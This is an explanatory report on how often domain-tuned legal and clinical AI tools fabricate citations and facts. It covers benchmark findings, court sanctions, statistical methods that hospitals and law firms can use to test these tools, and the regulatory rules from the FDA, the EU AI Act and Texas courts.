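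The systems were best at detecting the errors closest to fabrication. With search tools, all but the smallest model found more than 80% of nonexistent cases and mismatched names. They were worst at detecting wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. Gaps in the databases also caused false alarms, as in the Ukrainian study. Of 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

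Checking a claim is easier when the software has the right document. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the full text of a court decision and a one-line claim about it. The best models were right about 97% of the time. Claims that the decision contradicted were easier to catch than claims it did not support, and the hardest to catch were those that mentioned a plausible case the decision never cited. A model wrote the claims, so real errors may be harder or easier to spot.

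A second model can also filter out some wrong answers. When Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a cheap classification model chose the same one, wrong holdings fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. But the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on 10,000 of these legal questions, some with the right holding removed. This amounts to a matched comparison of domain adaptation, although it measures wrong choices rather than fabrication. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

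| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, including correct abstentions | 43.6% | 74.9% |
| Chose a holding when none was right | 21.8% | 38.1% |
| Abstained when a right holding was present | 58.1% | 7.2% |
| Wrong holdings per question asked | 17% | 20% |
| Wrong holdings per question answered | 47% | 27% |

Fine-tuning made the model's answers much more accurate, but it also made the model answer much more often. A lawyer who asked the same set of questions would therefore receive more wrong holdings than before. A firm that judged the training by accuracy alone would miss this increase.

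### What court records show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. By Demir's account, it listed 2,203 matters on October 19, 2026, of which 1,264 were from that year. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support, so the total is not a count of invented cases. It also leaves out any fabrication that nobody noticed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) explains that the database tracks legal decisions, so an invented case appears there only after a court has written about it.

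Afane and colleagues say that the reported incidents came largely from consumer chatbots rather than commercial legal research platforms. This doesn't establish that the platforms are safer, because chatbots also have far more users. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who seldom have access to an expensive legal database. Most legal professionals also use general-purpose AI at work. If chatbots accounted for 95% of both the incidents and the use, the two kinds of tool would be equally risky per use. The court records contain no usage figures, so they can't be used to make this comparison.

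Some court cases have involved specialist tools. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. According to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, a federal appeals court in April found errors in a brief in *U.S. v. Farris* whose author had used CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters product. Such errors can be misreadings of real cases, which were also the more common failure in Magesh and colleagues' examples.

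A dispute involving the insurer State Farm is a clearer case of invention, although the account comes from a blog. Brinsa writes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the company's outside lawyers admitted citing nonexistent authorities across eight court filings. The lawyer who had used the legal AI platform wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked its own citations.

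In another case, a lawyer told the court they had relied on Lexis+ AI because of its reputation and its assurance of accurate citations. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that the lawyer was later fined $3,500, and that LexisNexis has since talked about reducing hallucinations instead of promising there will be none.

We can't tell from a handful of cases how often specialist tools invent law, or whether further training affected this. In the State Farm and Lexis+ AI cases, though, the lawyers trusted the output because it came from a legal product, and benchmarks don't measure that trust. If users check a specialist tool less carefully than a chatbot, more of its errors could reach a court even if it makes fewer of them.

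### Clinical tools

Errors by clinical products are less likely to become public than errors by legal tools. Court filings are usually public, and the opposing side has a reason to check them. A clinical note is confidential, and if a note-writing tool adds a symptom, often only the doctor and the patient could know that nobody mentioned it. The Texas attorney general took action over the accuracy claims of Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital records. This suggests that suppliers' own figures are not a safe substitute for public evidence.

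Early tests of medical citations found the same pattern as the tests of legal tools. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a study of five general models on 1,200 medical questions. The four models without web search often gave web addresses that did not work. GPT-4 with web search avoided this, but up to 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it cited. In one answer, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator but cited a source that covered only another type. Search had largely replaced invented sources with real ones that did not support the text, which a busy doctor may find harder to notice. These models are now old, and none was a clinical product.

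The best-known fabrication by a specialist medical model came from Med-Gemini, which Google made by training its general Gemini models further on medical data. A 2024 paper by Google researchers included a Med-Gemini report on a head scan that listed an old infarct (an area of tissue killed by a stroke) in the "basilar ganglia", a structure that does not exist. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain, and the basilar artery is a blood vessel at the brain's base. The Verge reported in August 2025 that a neurologist, Bryan Moore, had spotted the error. Google described "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data.

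If Google's explanation is right, the model copied a human mistake rather than inventing a body part, and a radiologist would probably have recognized the intended term. But a reader who took the word literally might look for a problem in the basilar artery, which calls for different treatment. The explanation also points to a risk that the controlled experiments did not cover, which is that domain adaptation can teach a model the mistakes in real clinical text. One error can't show whether Med-Gemini makes more such mistakes than Gemini. That would require testing both models on the same scans.

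## What hospitals and law firms should test before use

A hospital or law firm can run its own test comparing a specialist model with its base model. In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) write that buyers choose specialist models on the untested assumption that these models hallucinate less. They conclude the opposite, but they rely on Kim and colleagues' figures for unrelated medical and general models, which can't settle the question.

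Health and legal bodies already recommend local testing. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, advises hospitals to request model cards (suppliers' summaries of a model) and to test on local data. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, offers a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI, but the certificate does not validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. For lawyers, the International Legal Technology Association's guide to document disclosure recommends agreeing on benchmarks and setting failure thresholds before deployment. The test design below, including the comparison with the base model, is inferred from the experiments and not taken from this guidance.

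### Six versions to compare

The buyer needs to compare the tuned model, its base model and a current general model that the buyer could use instead. Each model answers the same questions with retrieval off and then on, using the same documents and search software. The results in the last column show why each comparison matters.

| Comparison | What it shows | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned and base, both from memory | What the training did to recall and guessing | The legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash invented 11.1% of its citations, its base 14.9% |
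| Tuned and base, both with retrieval | Whether any gain survives in the finished product | OpenThai 2.0 Legal never searched and invented 19.4%, its base 6.7% |
| Tuned from memory, base with retrieval | Whether documents could replace the training | On recent events, retrieval added 23 to 42 points of accuracy, training with paraphrases 4 to 11 |
| Tuned and current general model, both with retrieval | Whether the specialist model is worth buying | The leading commercial models invented almost no Thai statutes |

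When a model fails with retrieval on, the buyer can repeat the question with the right document in the prompt. Akarajaradwong and colleagues did this to distinguish poor search from poor use of the law. The larger SEA-LION model did much better when given the court's sections than when relying on search, so much of its trouble came from the search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 6.4 out of 10 either way, so better search would probably have helped little.

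For a fair comparison, the buyer should also choose the best prompt for each model separately. Jeong and colleagues tried 11 prompt formats with ten sets of worked examples, and kept the best of the 110 combinations for each model. Five prompts and 50 practice questions could be enough for a buyer, as long as the same prompts are tried on every model and the practice questions are kept out of the final test. At least one prompt should tell the model to abstain when unsure. Among the prompts that lead a model to answer an agreed share of the questions, the buyer should pick the one that produces the fewest fabrications. Without that minimum share, a prompt that made the model refuse every question would win.

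### Choosing the questions

A test of 500 questions could have this mix:

| Kind of question | Number | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests from recent work | 300 | The same Westlaw tool was 42% accurate on researchers' questions and about 90% on its supplier's |
| Questions with no right answer | 50 | Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's wrong choices on such questions from 22% to 38% |
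| False premises | 50 | MedGemma-4B detected 2.4% of false assumptions about images |
| Recent changes in law or guidelines | 50 | Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled |
| Requests for references | 50 | All seven scientific models had lower citation scores than their base models |

The buyer should report a separate rate for each kind of question. A combined rate would depend on how many trick questions the buyer included, and would not measure how often the system fabricates in actual work.

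Questions about recent changes should test changes that alter the answer. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave models current law instead of the law in force at the time, grades fell by 0.79 points if the legislature had repealed the relevant section, but did not fall if only the wording had changed. Some questions should also cover events before the change, since a lawyer may need the old rule.

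The answer key also goes out of date. Two years after Akarajaradwong and colleagues built an earlier benchmark, 2.3% of the citations in its main part no longer matched the law, including one to the section on the age of marriage. Each answer therefore needs a date, and someone should review the key before each new round of testing.

A model's training data may include published test questions. Jeong and colleagues excluded the three Med42 models from their tests of medical knowledge because the developers had trained them on the same question sets. Questions from a buyer's own recent work mostly avoid this problem, but a supplier may see them during the test. Akarajaradwong and colleagues keep their 500 test questions private, publish 498 similar ones, and hold 672 in reserve in case the test set leaks. If a model does much better on the published set than on the private one, it was probably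 trained on the published questions.

A buyer can likewise hold back some test questions and use the contract to protect the rest. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry coalition, recommends forbidding suppliers to train on a customer's data without written consent. That clause should also cover test questions.

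### Grading the answers

Software can extract every reference and look it up, but a human grader should then read the cited passage to see whether it supports the claim. Liu and colleagues' five kinds of error make a useful checklist for legal references: nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misdescribed holdings. Before counting a reference as invented, the grader should look for it in a second source, because databases have gaps.

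The database used to check citations should also be independent of the product. Ovcharov tested LEX Chat, a Ukrainian legal assistant that retrieves text from the same court records as the database used to check its citations. LEX Chat scored highest of five systems when that database was small, but its lead almost disappeared when the database was more complete. It differed more clearly in how often it cited no statute, which happened in 21 of 100 answers, compared with six to nine for the other systems.

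Graders should record abstentions as well as fabrications, so that the buyer can calculate the fabrication rate per question asked and per question answered. They should also log how often the model searched, because the answers alone may not show this.

Buyers should record the severity of each error in a separate column. Alshahrani and Behzad describe a five-level scale for errors about medical images, from minor ones that do not affect the diagnosis to catastrophic ones that would change the patient's treatment. A law firm could ask whether an error would change its advice or mislead a court. Buyers should report the number of errors at each level, because an average could hide one invented dose among many trivial mistakes.

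The graders should be doctors, pharmacists or lawyers who don't know which system wrote each answer. Someone else should remove product names and shuffle the answers. Length and style may still reveal which system wrote an answer, so blinding reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it. Two people should first grade the answers independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading when fabrications are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 20 of 400 answers, but only ten of the flags are for the same answers. They agree on 380 answers, or 95%, yet they agree on only ten of the 30 answers that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa makes the problem visible:

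kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here the expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.47. The graders should discuss their disagreements and tighten the definition of a fabrication before grading the rest.

Automated graders can reduce this work but can't replace it. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations in Liu and colleagues' test but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues had put errors into half of the real brief excerpts, far more than a good product should produce. When errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. For example, if 30 of 3,000 references are invented, a checker that catches 84% of invented references and wrongly flags 2% of real ones will catch about 25 invented references and raise about 59 false alarms.

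People therefore need to review every flagged answer and a random sample of unflagged answers. ILTA recommends a similar check, called elusion testing, to find relevant documents that software has wrongly set aside.

### How many questions are enough

A clean test does not show that a model never fabricates. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no fabrications in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n:

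| Outputs with no fabrications | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital that finds no fabrications in 300 discharge summaries can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1%. If it produces 1,000 summaries a week, almost ten could still contain fabrications. One fabrication in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. These figures assume that the test outputs resemble real work and are independent, so asking 30 questions ten times each would reveal less than asking 300 different ones.

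Comparing two models on the same questions calls for a paired test. Suppose that in a test of 500 questions only the tuned model fabricates on 40, and only the base model on 20. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which both fabricate or neither does, because these don't favour either model. It then asks how likely such an uneven split would be if the two models were equally prone to fabricate:

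(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400/60 ≈ 6.7

The test statistic is above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and corresponds to p ≈ 0.01. The tuned model fabricates on four more questions per hundred, with a 95% confidence interval of about one to seven, which is good evidence that it fabricates more on similar questions under the same conditions. The result doesn't show whether the additional fabrications are serious, or whether the tuned model fabricates more per answer, since it may also have answered more questions.

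Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If both models also fabricated on the same 30 questions, the totals would be 70 and 50. Treating these as results from two separate sets of questions would give p ≈ 0.05, which is borderline. The number of questions also matters. A split of eight to four on 100 questions has the same ratio, but the exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.39.

Six versions allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. The buyer should therefore name the main comparison in advance, normally the tuned model against its base with retrieval on.

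### Keeping the cost down

Running the models usually costs less than grading their answers. In the Thai test, the cost of answering one question with search ranged from a tenth of a cent to $1.74, so 500 questions would cost at most about $870 per model. Six versions answering 500 questions each would produce 3,000 answers, and one grader would need 250 hours to grade them at five minutes per answer.

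A buyer can start with 100 questions and drop any version that does badly. A model that fabricates in 5% of its answers has only a 0.6% chance of answering all 100 without fabricating, so a small test can rule out a poor tool, but it can't show that a tool is safe enough. The buyer can then run the full test on the remaining versions, including the base model if it wants to measure the effect of the training.

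The amount of testing should also depend on the possible harm. The Health Sector Coordinating Council rates a tool as medium impact if clinicians make the final decision, and as high impact if it recommends medication doses automatically. The Council advises small and rural organisations to concentrate on essential questions. By inference, 300 ordinary questions might be enough for a tool if a clinician checks every output, but a tool might need 3,000 if its invented doses could go unnoticed.

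Several hospitals or firms could share the testing. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* discusses how expensive benchmarks and confidential data make legal AI hard to assess. Organisations could exchange questions that contain no client or patient details and each grade some of the answers.

### What to demand of suppliers

The buyer needs some information that only the supplier has. The table separates demands that appear in published guidance from those inferred from the evidence.

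| Demand | Basis |
|---|---|
| Names and versions of the base model and any other outside models | Guidance: the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends disclosing outside models, and ILTA suggests recording the model's name and version |
| Sources of the training data | Guidance: Health Sector Coordinating Council |
| Date on which the training data end | Inference from tests on amended and repealed law |
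| Results for the tuned and base models, question by question | Inference from matched comparisons; averages alone do not allow a paired test |
| Definition of "hallucination" behind any advertised rate | Inference from the different definitions that suppliers and researchers use |
| Notice of updates, with a right to delay or reject them | Guidance: Health Sector Coordinating Council, which suggests 30 days for routine updates and 72 hours for urgent security patches |

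Some suppliers will refuse to name the base model. ILTA warns that document-review suppliers may not tell customers which model they use or when they replace it. Litig, a group of law firms and legal technology suppliers, has a voluntary charter that includes a standard form for suppliers to describe their technology, data and testing methods. However, Legal IT Insider's *Litig unveils AI Transparency Charter to promote responsible AI adoption* reports that the charter does not ask suppliers to disclose commercially sensitive information.

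A supplier can keep the base model's name secret and still provide the comparison. It could run the base model on the buyer's questions and return the answers under a code name, or let an independent evaluator do so under a confidentiality agreement. If it trained a separate low-rank adapter, it could run the base model by switching the adapter off. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can still compare the finished product with a current general model given the same documents. This may be enough to decide whether to buy, but the buyer couldn't attribute any improvement to the specialist training.

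### Retesting after changes

A test result applies only to the combination of model, documents, search software and instructions that was tested. Changing the search method or switching to a newer model can raise the error rate. The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, for example, raised the rate of invented citations.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends validation after every update, upgrade or change. It warns that major updates often reset customers' settings to the supplier's defaults. If a reset removed an instruction to abstain, a model might start guessing again even though its weights had not changed. The contract should therefore require notice and retesting when the model, document collection or hidden prompt changes. This specific list is an inference from the experiments.

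A minor change may need only a shorter test that includes every question the product has already failed and some new ones. A new model needs the full test. Either way, the buyer can use McNemar's test to compare the old and new versions on the same questions. The Council also recommends trying updates in a test environment first and having a way to return to the previous version.

Regular checks can catch changes the supplier did not announce. Suppose a firm checks 100 references from its legal tool each month and investigates if four or more are invented. If the rate rose from 1.23% to 6.57%, as it did between those two ChatGPT models, the check would have about a 90% chance of triggering an investigation in the first month. If the rate stayed at 1.23%, it would trigger a false alarm in about 4% of months. These figures assume that errors are independent, so a firm whose errors cluster in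 a few documents should sample references from many documents. When a product exceeds its failure threshold, ILTA advises recording the result and switching to manual or alternative methods until the problem is fixed.

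## What regulators and professional bodies require and could require

None of the American, European or British rules described here requires the supplier of a specialist model to test it against its base model. Medical regulators can demand evidence about a finished product before it goes on sale, but only if the product counts as a medical device. Legal research tools generally need no approval, and if one invents a case, the courts hold the person who filed the citation responsible.

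### When a medical model counts as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Domain adaptation doesn't affect this classification, so a general model sold for diagnosis can be a device, and a model trained on millions of clinical notes probably isn't one if its maker sells it only for billing.

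Congress's definition of a medical device excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains the four conditions, all of which software must meet to be excluded.

| Condition | Example of software that fails it |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices | A model that looks for nodules in CT scans |
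| Works with medical information, such as records, test results and guidelines | A model that relies on data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| Supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | A chatbot that recommends treatments to patients |
| Lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | A tool for emergencies that leave no time to check |

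A tool that gives one recommendation instead of a list would normally fail the third condition. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that suggests a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation. The radiology software would be a device if it analysed the scan itself.

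The fourth condition matters most for fabrication. To meet it, the FDA recommends that suppliers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, what data they used and what their clinical studies found. It does not ask for a fabrication rate or a comparison with the base model. The condition assumes that the basis shown to the clinician is real. If a model invents a trial, the clinician has nothing to review. If it cites a real guideline for something that isn't in it, the clinician has to open the guideline to find out. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which grows when people are short of time.

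The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the maker's intended purpose but has no equivalent exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. A hospital can make a device for its own use without that assessment if it documents the design, runs a quality system and shows that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

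Great Britain's medical device rules are based on older EU law and put much of this software in the lowest class, for which makers certify their own compliance. NHS England advised in 2025 that a note-taking tool that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but that one using generative AI to summarise a consultation probably is. Both the EU and Britain require evidence that a device performs as intended, but neither specifically requires makers to measure fabrication.

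### How the FDA treats changes and generative AI

A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, but the maker can have planned changes authorised in advance under a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, first finalised in December 2024, the maker should describe each change, explain how it will test the change, and assess the effects by comparing the changed device with the unchanged one. A company that wanted to retrain its model on each year's guidelines could therefore have to compare the new version with the old. This matched comparison is useful, but the old version may already be a tuned model, and the plan need not cover the general model it came from.

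Change plans are voluntary and FDA guidance is not binding, so Alshahrani and Behzad overstate the force of this guidance and a January 2025 draft when they argue that the two make managing hallucinations a continuing obligation.

The FDA has no settled policy for devices that use generative AI. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which implies that the generative tools clinicians already use have not gone through device review. The agency published a discussion paper in August and took comments until October 19. According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* web page, the paper is not guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect.

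*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes grading risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It describes two stages of testing before sale. First, benchmarks would measure clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. Then the maker would confirm the results with real patient records, actors playing patients, or "shadow" use, in which the software runs alongside clinicians without affecting care. These methods could detect fabrication, but the paper doesn't set an acceptable rate of it.

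Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that device makers would have to evaluate the finished device rather than the general model inside it. Developers of general models could voluntarily file information about them with the FDA, and device makers could refer to it with permission. This might give the FDA more information about the base model but give hospitals none. Formal guidance could be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that the main guidance came years after a 2021 action plan.

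### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems people build with them. The developer of a general-purpose model must, among other things, document it and publish a summary of its training data. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on these duties only if the change is large. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model.

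Few hospitals or law firms would come close to this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of training tokens, so if the size stays the same, the threshold is about a third of the original number of tokens. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more. The German medical models discussed earlier needed a median of 3.5 billion tokens to make most of their gain in exam accuracy, about 1,400 times fewer.

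A company can become the provider of a high-risk *system* much more easily, for example by giving a general model a new purpose that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems include medical devices that need a notified body's assessment and tools that courts use to research and apply the law, but not similar tools used by law firms. A hospital that puts a high-risk system into service under its own name can also be a provider, even if it never sells the system.

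Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must state in the instructions for use what that level is and which metrics they used. A provider could comply by reporting accuracy on exam questions, which wouldn't show how often the system invents references.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules applied to court tools from August 2, 2026, and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2, 2027, for court tools and August 2, 2028, for medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 15 does not bind medical devices under either timetable. Whether it binds court tools depends on whether the delay was adopted, which suppliers can check in the current consolidated text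 of the Act.

### Why the duty in law falls on the lawyer

American courts and bar authorities regulate lawyers, not the companies that sell them research tools. No federal agency approves legal databases. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality and honesty towards the court, to their use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and binding rules come from the states and the courts.

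According to the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who checks a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and finds them accurate need not reread all the remaining contracts. The opinion also suggests that a tool designed for legal practice may need less checking, especially if the lawyer's experience with it justifies relying on it. Test results support the example better than the suggestion about legal tools, since products built for lawyers have made frequent errors.

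Courts could already punish invented citations under general rules. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, and in 2023 a federal judge in *Mata v. Avianca* used it to fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases ChatGPT had invented. Whether courts also need a rule about AI is disputed. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, proposed making lawyers certify that they had checked any AI-generated text. An article in The Texas Lawbook objected that this largely duplicated existing rules and could lead to side disputes about how lawyers had used AI. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) reports that many lawyers also told the court they were already responsible for accuracy, and that the court dropped the proposal in June 2024.

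In February 2026 the same court sanctioned a Texas lawyer for an AI-drafted brief "riddled with fabricated quotations and assertions", as Berg (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Sanctions Atty Over AI-Generated Errors In Brief*. The court evidently did not need the abandoned rule to punish her, but it is less clear from the case whether a certificate would have made her check the brief.

State courts have been more willing to write new rules. Since June 15, 2026, lawyers in Florida have had to certify that the decisions they cite exist and are cited accurately, and courts can sanction both lawyers and people representing themselves, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). Ambrogi (2026) explains in *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* that the Florida Supreme Court mainly wanted to replace a patchwork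 of local orders.

The Supreme Court of Texas proposed a similar rule in June. Its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would require anyone who signs a filing to represent that they have verified its accuracy, "including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The signer would vouch for the filing's good faith only "to the best of" their knowledge, but that qualification doesn't apply to the promise about fabrication. A lawyer who trusted a legal research tool could therefore breach the rule without knowing that a case was invented.

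The proposal also limits punishment. The court must presume good faith, let the signer respond, and give written reasons. Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, but before imposing the most severe ones, a judge must try a lesser sanction or explain why it wouldn't be enough. The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026, although Demir still described it as a proposal later that month.

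According to the Texas court's commentary, the rule is not meant for disputes over how to interpret real authorities. This exclusion is sensible because lawyers often disagree about what a case means, but it is sometimes hard to apply. When a filing cites a real case for something the case does not support, as many in Charlotin's database do, a court might treat the error as either a fabricated holding or a bad interpretation.

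Demir reports that California's courts must adopt policies on their own use of generative AI that address hallucinated output, and that the State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Rules about filings don't cover contracts or letters of advice, where a judge or opposing lawyer is unlikely to look up the citations.

### The Pieces settlement

Consumer protection law can reach suppliers that other rules miss. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one per 100,000, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data.

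The Texas attorney general alleged that Pieces's accuracy claims were false, misleading or deceptive under the state's consumer protection law. The two sides announced a settlement in September 2024. For five years, Pieces must define any measure of its generative AI's accuracy that it advertises and explain how it calculated the measure, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. The company must also tell customers what types of data or models it used in training, and disclose known limitations and risks to patients.

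The settlement included no fine, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal that it had reported its rate accurately, using its own severity scale, and that no industry-wide scale existed for hallucinations in hospital summaries (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*).

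No court ruled on the dispute, so the settlement is not evidence of the software's true error rate. But the claim would have been very hard to support. If the rate is per summary, showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination. At five minutes each, a human reviewer would need 25,000 hours to check them. The claim also covers only "severe" hallucinations, which excludes any that the company considered less serious.

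Under the agreement, buyers come closer to learning what is inside a specialist model than they do under most rules, but Pieces still doesn't have to show that its model fabricates less than the model it started from. Regulators have some reason not to require this comparison. Their main concern is whether a product is safe enough to use, and a tuned model can be safer than a poor base model and still be dangerous. The comparison becomes relevant when a supplier says that specialist training reduces fabrication, or when the buyer could use the base model instead.

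### Testing before sale

Of the four main options, only testing before sale could stop a bad product before anyone relies on it. It would suit clinical software particularly well, because a doctor reading a note about someone else's consultation may have no practical way to notice an invented symptom. A regulator could also require the tests to include a minimum number of questions, blinded graders and a separate count of fabrications, which individual buyers may not be able to negotiate.

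The results can soon go out of date. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these products can change through their models, prompts, retrieval and guardrails. Lenz adds that performance can drift even without a discrete change, whereas existing quality rules call for new checks when the design changes. If another company updates the underlying general model, the supplier may not control the change. The FDA's paper asks how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect such updates.

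Regulators could ask for less certainty before sale and more monitoring afterwards. The FDA is considering this approach. Monitoring could include repeated benchmarks and clinicians' review of a sample of outputs. Lenz is sceptical because the agency has offered similar flexibility before but has been reluctant to use it. The approach also makes early patients bear more of the risk. It is easier to defend for software that drafts a letter for a doctor to edit than for software that changes a dose.

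Cost is a serious objection to requiring tests from hospitals that tune open models themselves, because they can't spread it over hundreds of customers as a supplier can. If testing each update took several hundred hours of clinicians' time, small hospitals might stop updating their models, and outdated medical advice is also dangerous. They might instead use an untuned general model that nobody had tested for the purpose. Exempting hospitals completely would be hard to justify, since a fabricated dose is equally harmful whoever trained the model. A regulator could reduce the burden by providing shared test questions and accepting a shorter test for tools whose output a clinician always checks.

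### Mandatory disclosure of comparative results

A disclosure rule would let suppliers sell without approval but make them publish results for the tuned model, its base model and perhaps a current general model. Buyers often can't produce these results themselves, because they don't know which base model the supplier used or can't run it under the same conditions.

The choice of numbers matters. Demir argues that evaluations of legal tools should report two kinds of error alongside accuracy: citing an authority when none fits, and declining to answer when one does. To compare systems, Demir uses the score

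cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than sending a lawyer to check an answer needlessly. Gemini 3.8 Flash on its own gave wrong citations on 18.4% of questions and caused unnecessary reviews on 3.0%. With a second model checking its answers, the figures were 9.4% and 12.7%. If the two errors are equally bad (k = 1), the costs are 21.4 and 22.1, so the second model isn't worth having. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, they are 95.0 and 59.7, and it clearly is. Accuracy was about 78% in both cases, so a supplier that published only accuracy would hide the difference. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research and thinks that the firm, not the supplier, should choose how much risk to accept.

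Suppliers could respond to a disclosure rule by choosing easy questions. The conflicting accuracy figures for Westlaw's tool show that such figures mean little unless readers know how the tool was tested, so the rule would have to set the definitions and require all suppliers to use at least some of the same questions. Those questions would eventually leak into training data and need replacing. Some suppliers would also object to naming their base model, but an independent tester could publish the comparison without the name.

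A comparison with the base model can make a bad product look good. A supplier that cut a model's rate of fabricated citations from 40% to 20% could truthfully advertise that it had halved fabrication. A disclosure rule should therefore require the rates for both models as well as the difference. Disclosure would be less useful when a hospital tunes its own model, since there is no outside buyer to inform. The hospital could still give the results to its clinicians, who need to know how carefully to check the output.

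### Incident reporting

Reports from users can reveal rare errors that a test of a few hundred questions would miss, and problems that appear only after an update. American medical device makers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions likely to cause them, and the EU and Britain have similar systems. These rules often wouldn't cover a fabrication that a nurse catches in time, and they wouldn't apply to documentation software that isn't a medical device. A broader system could collect these near misses.

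Incident reporting could not produce a reliable fabrication rate. Suppose two hospitals each produce 1,000 summaries a week and 1% contain a fabrication. If one checks every summary and the other checks a tenth, the first will report about ten incidents a week and the second about one, so the more careful hospital will look ten times worse. Penalties based on the number of reports would add to this problem by discouraging people from checking.

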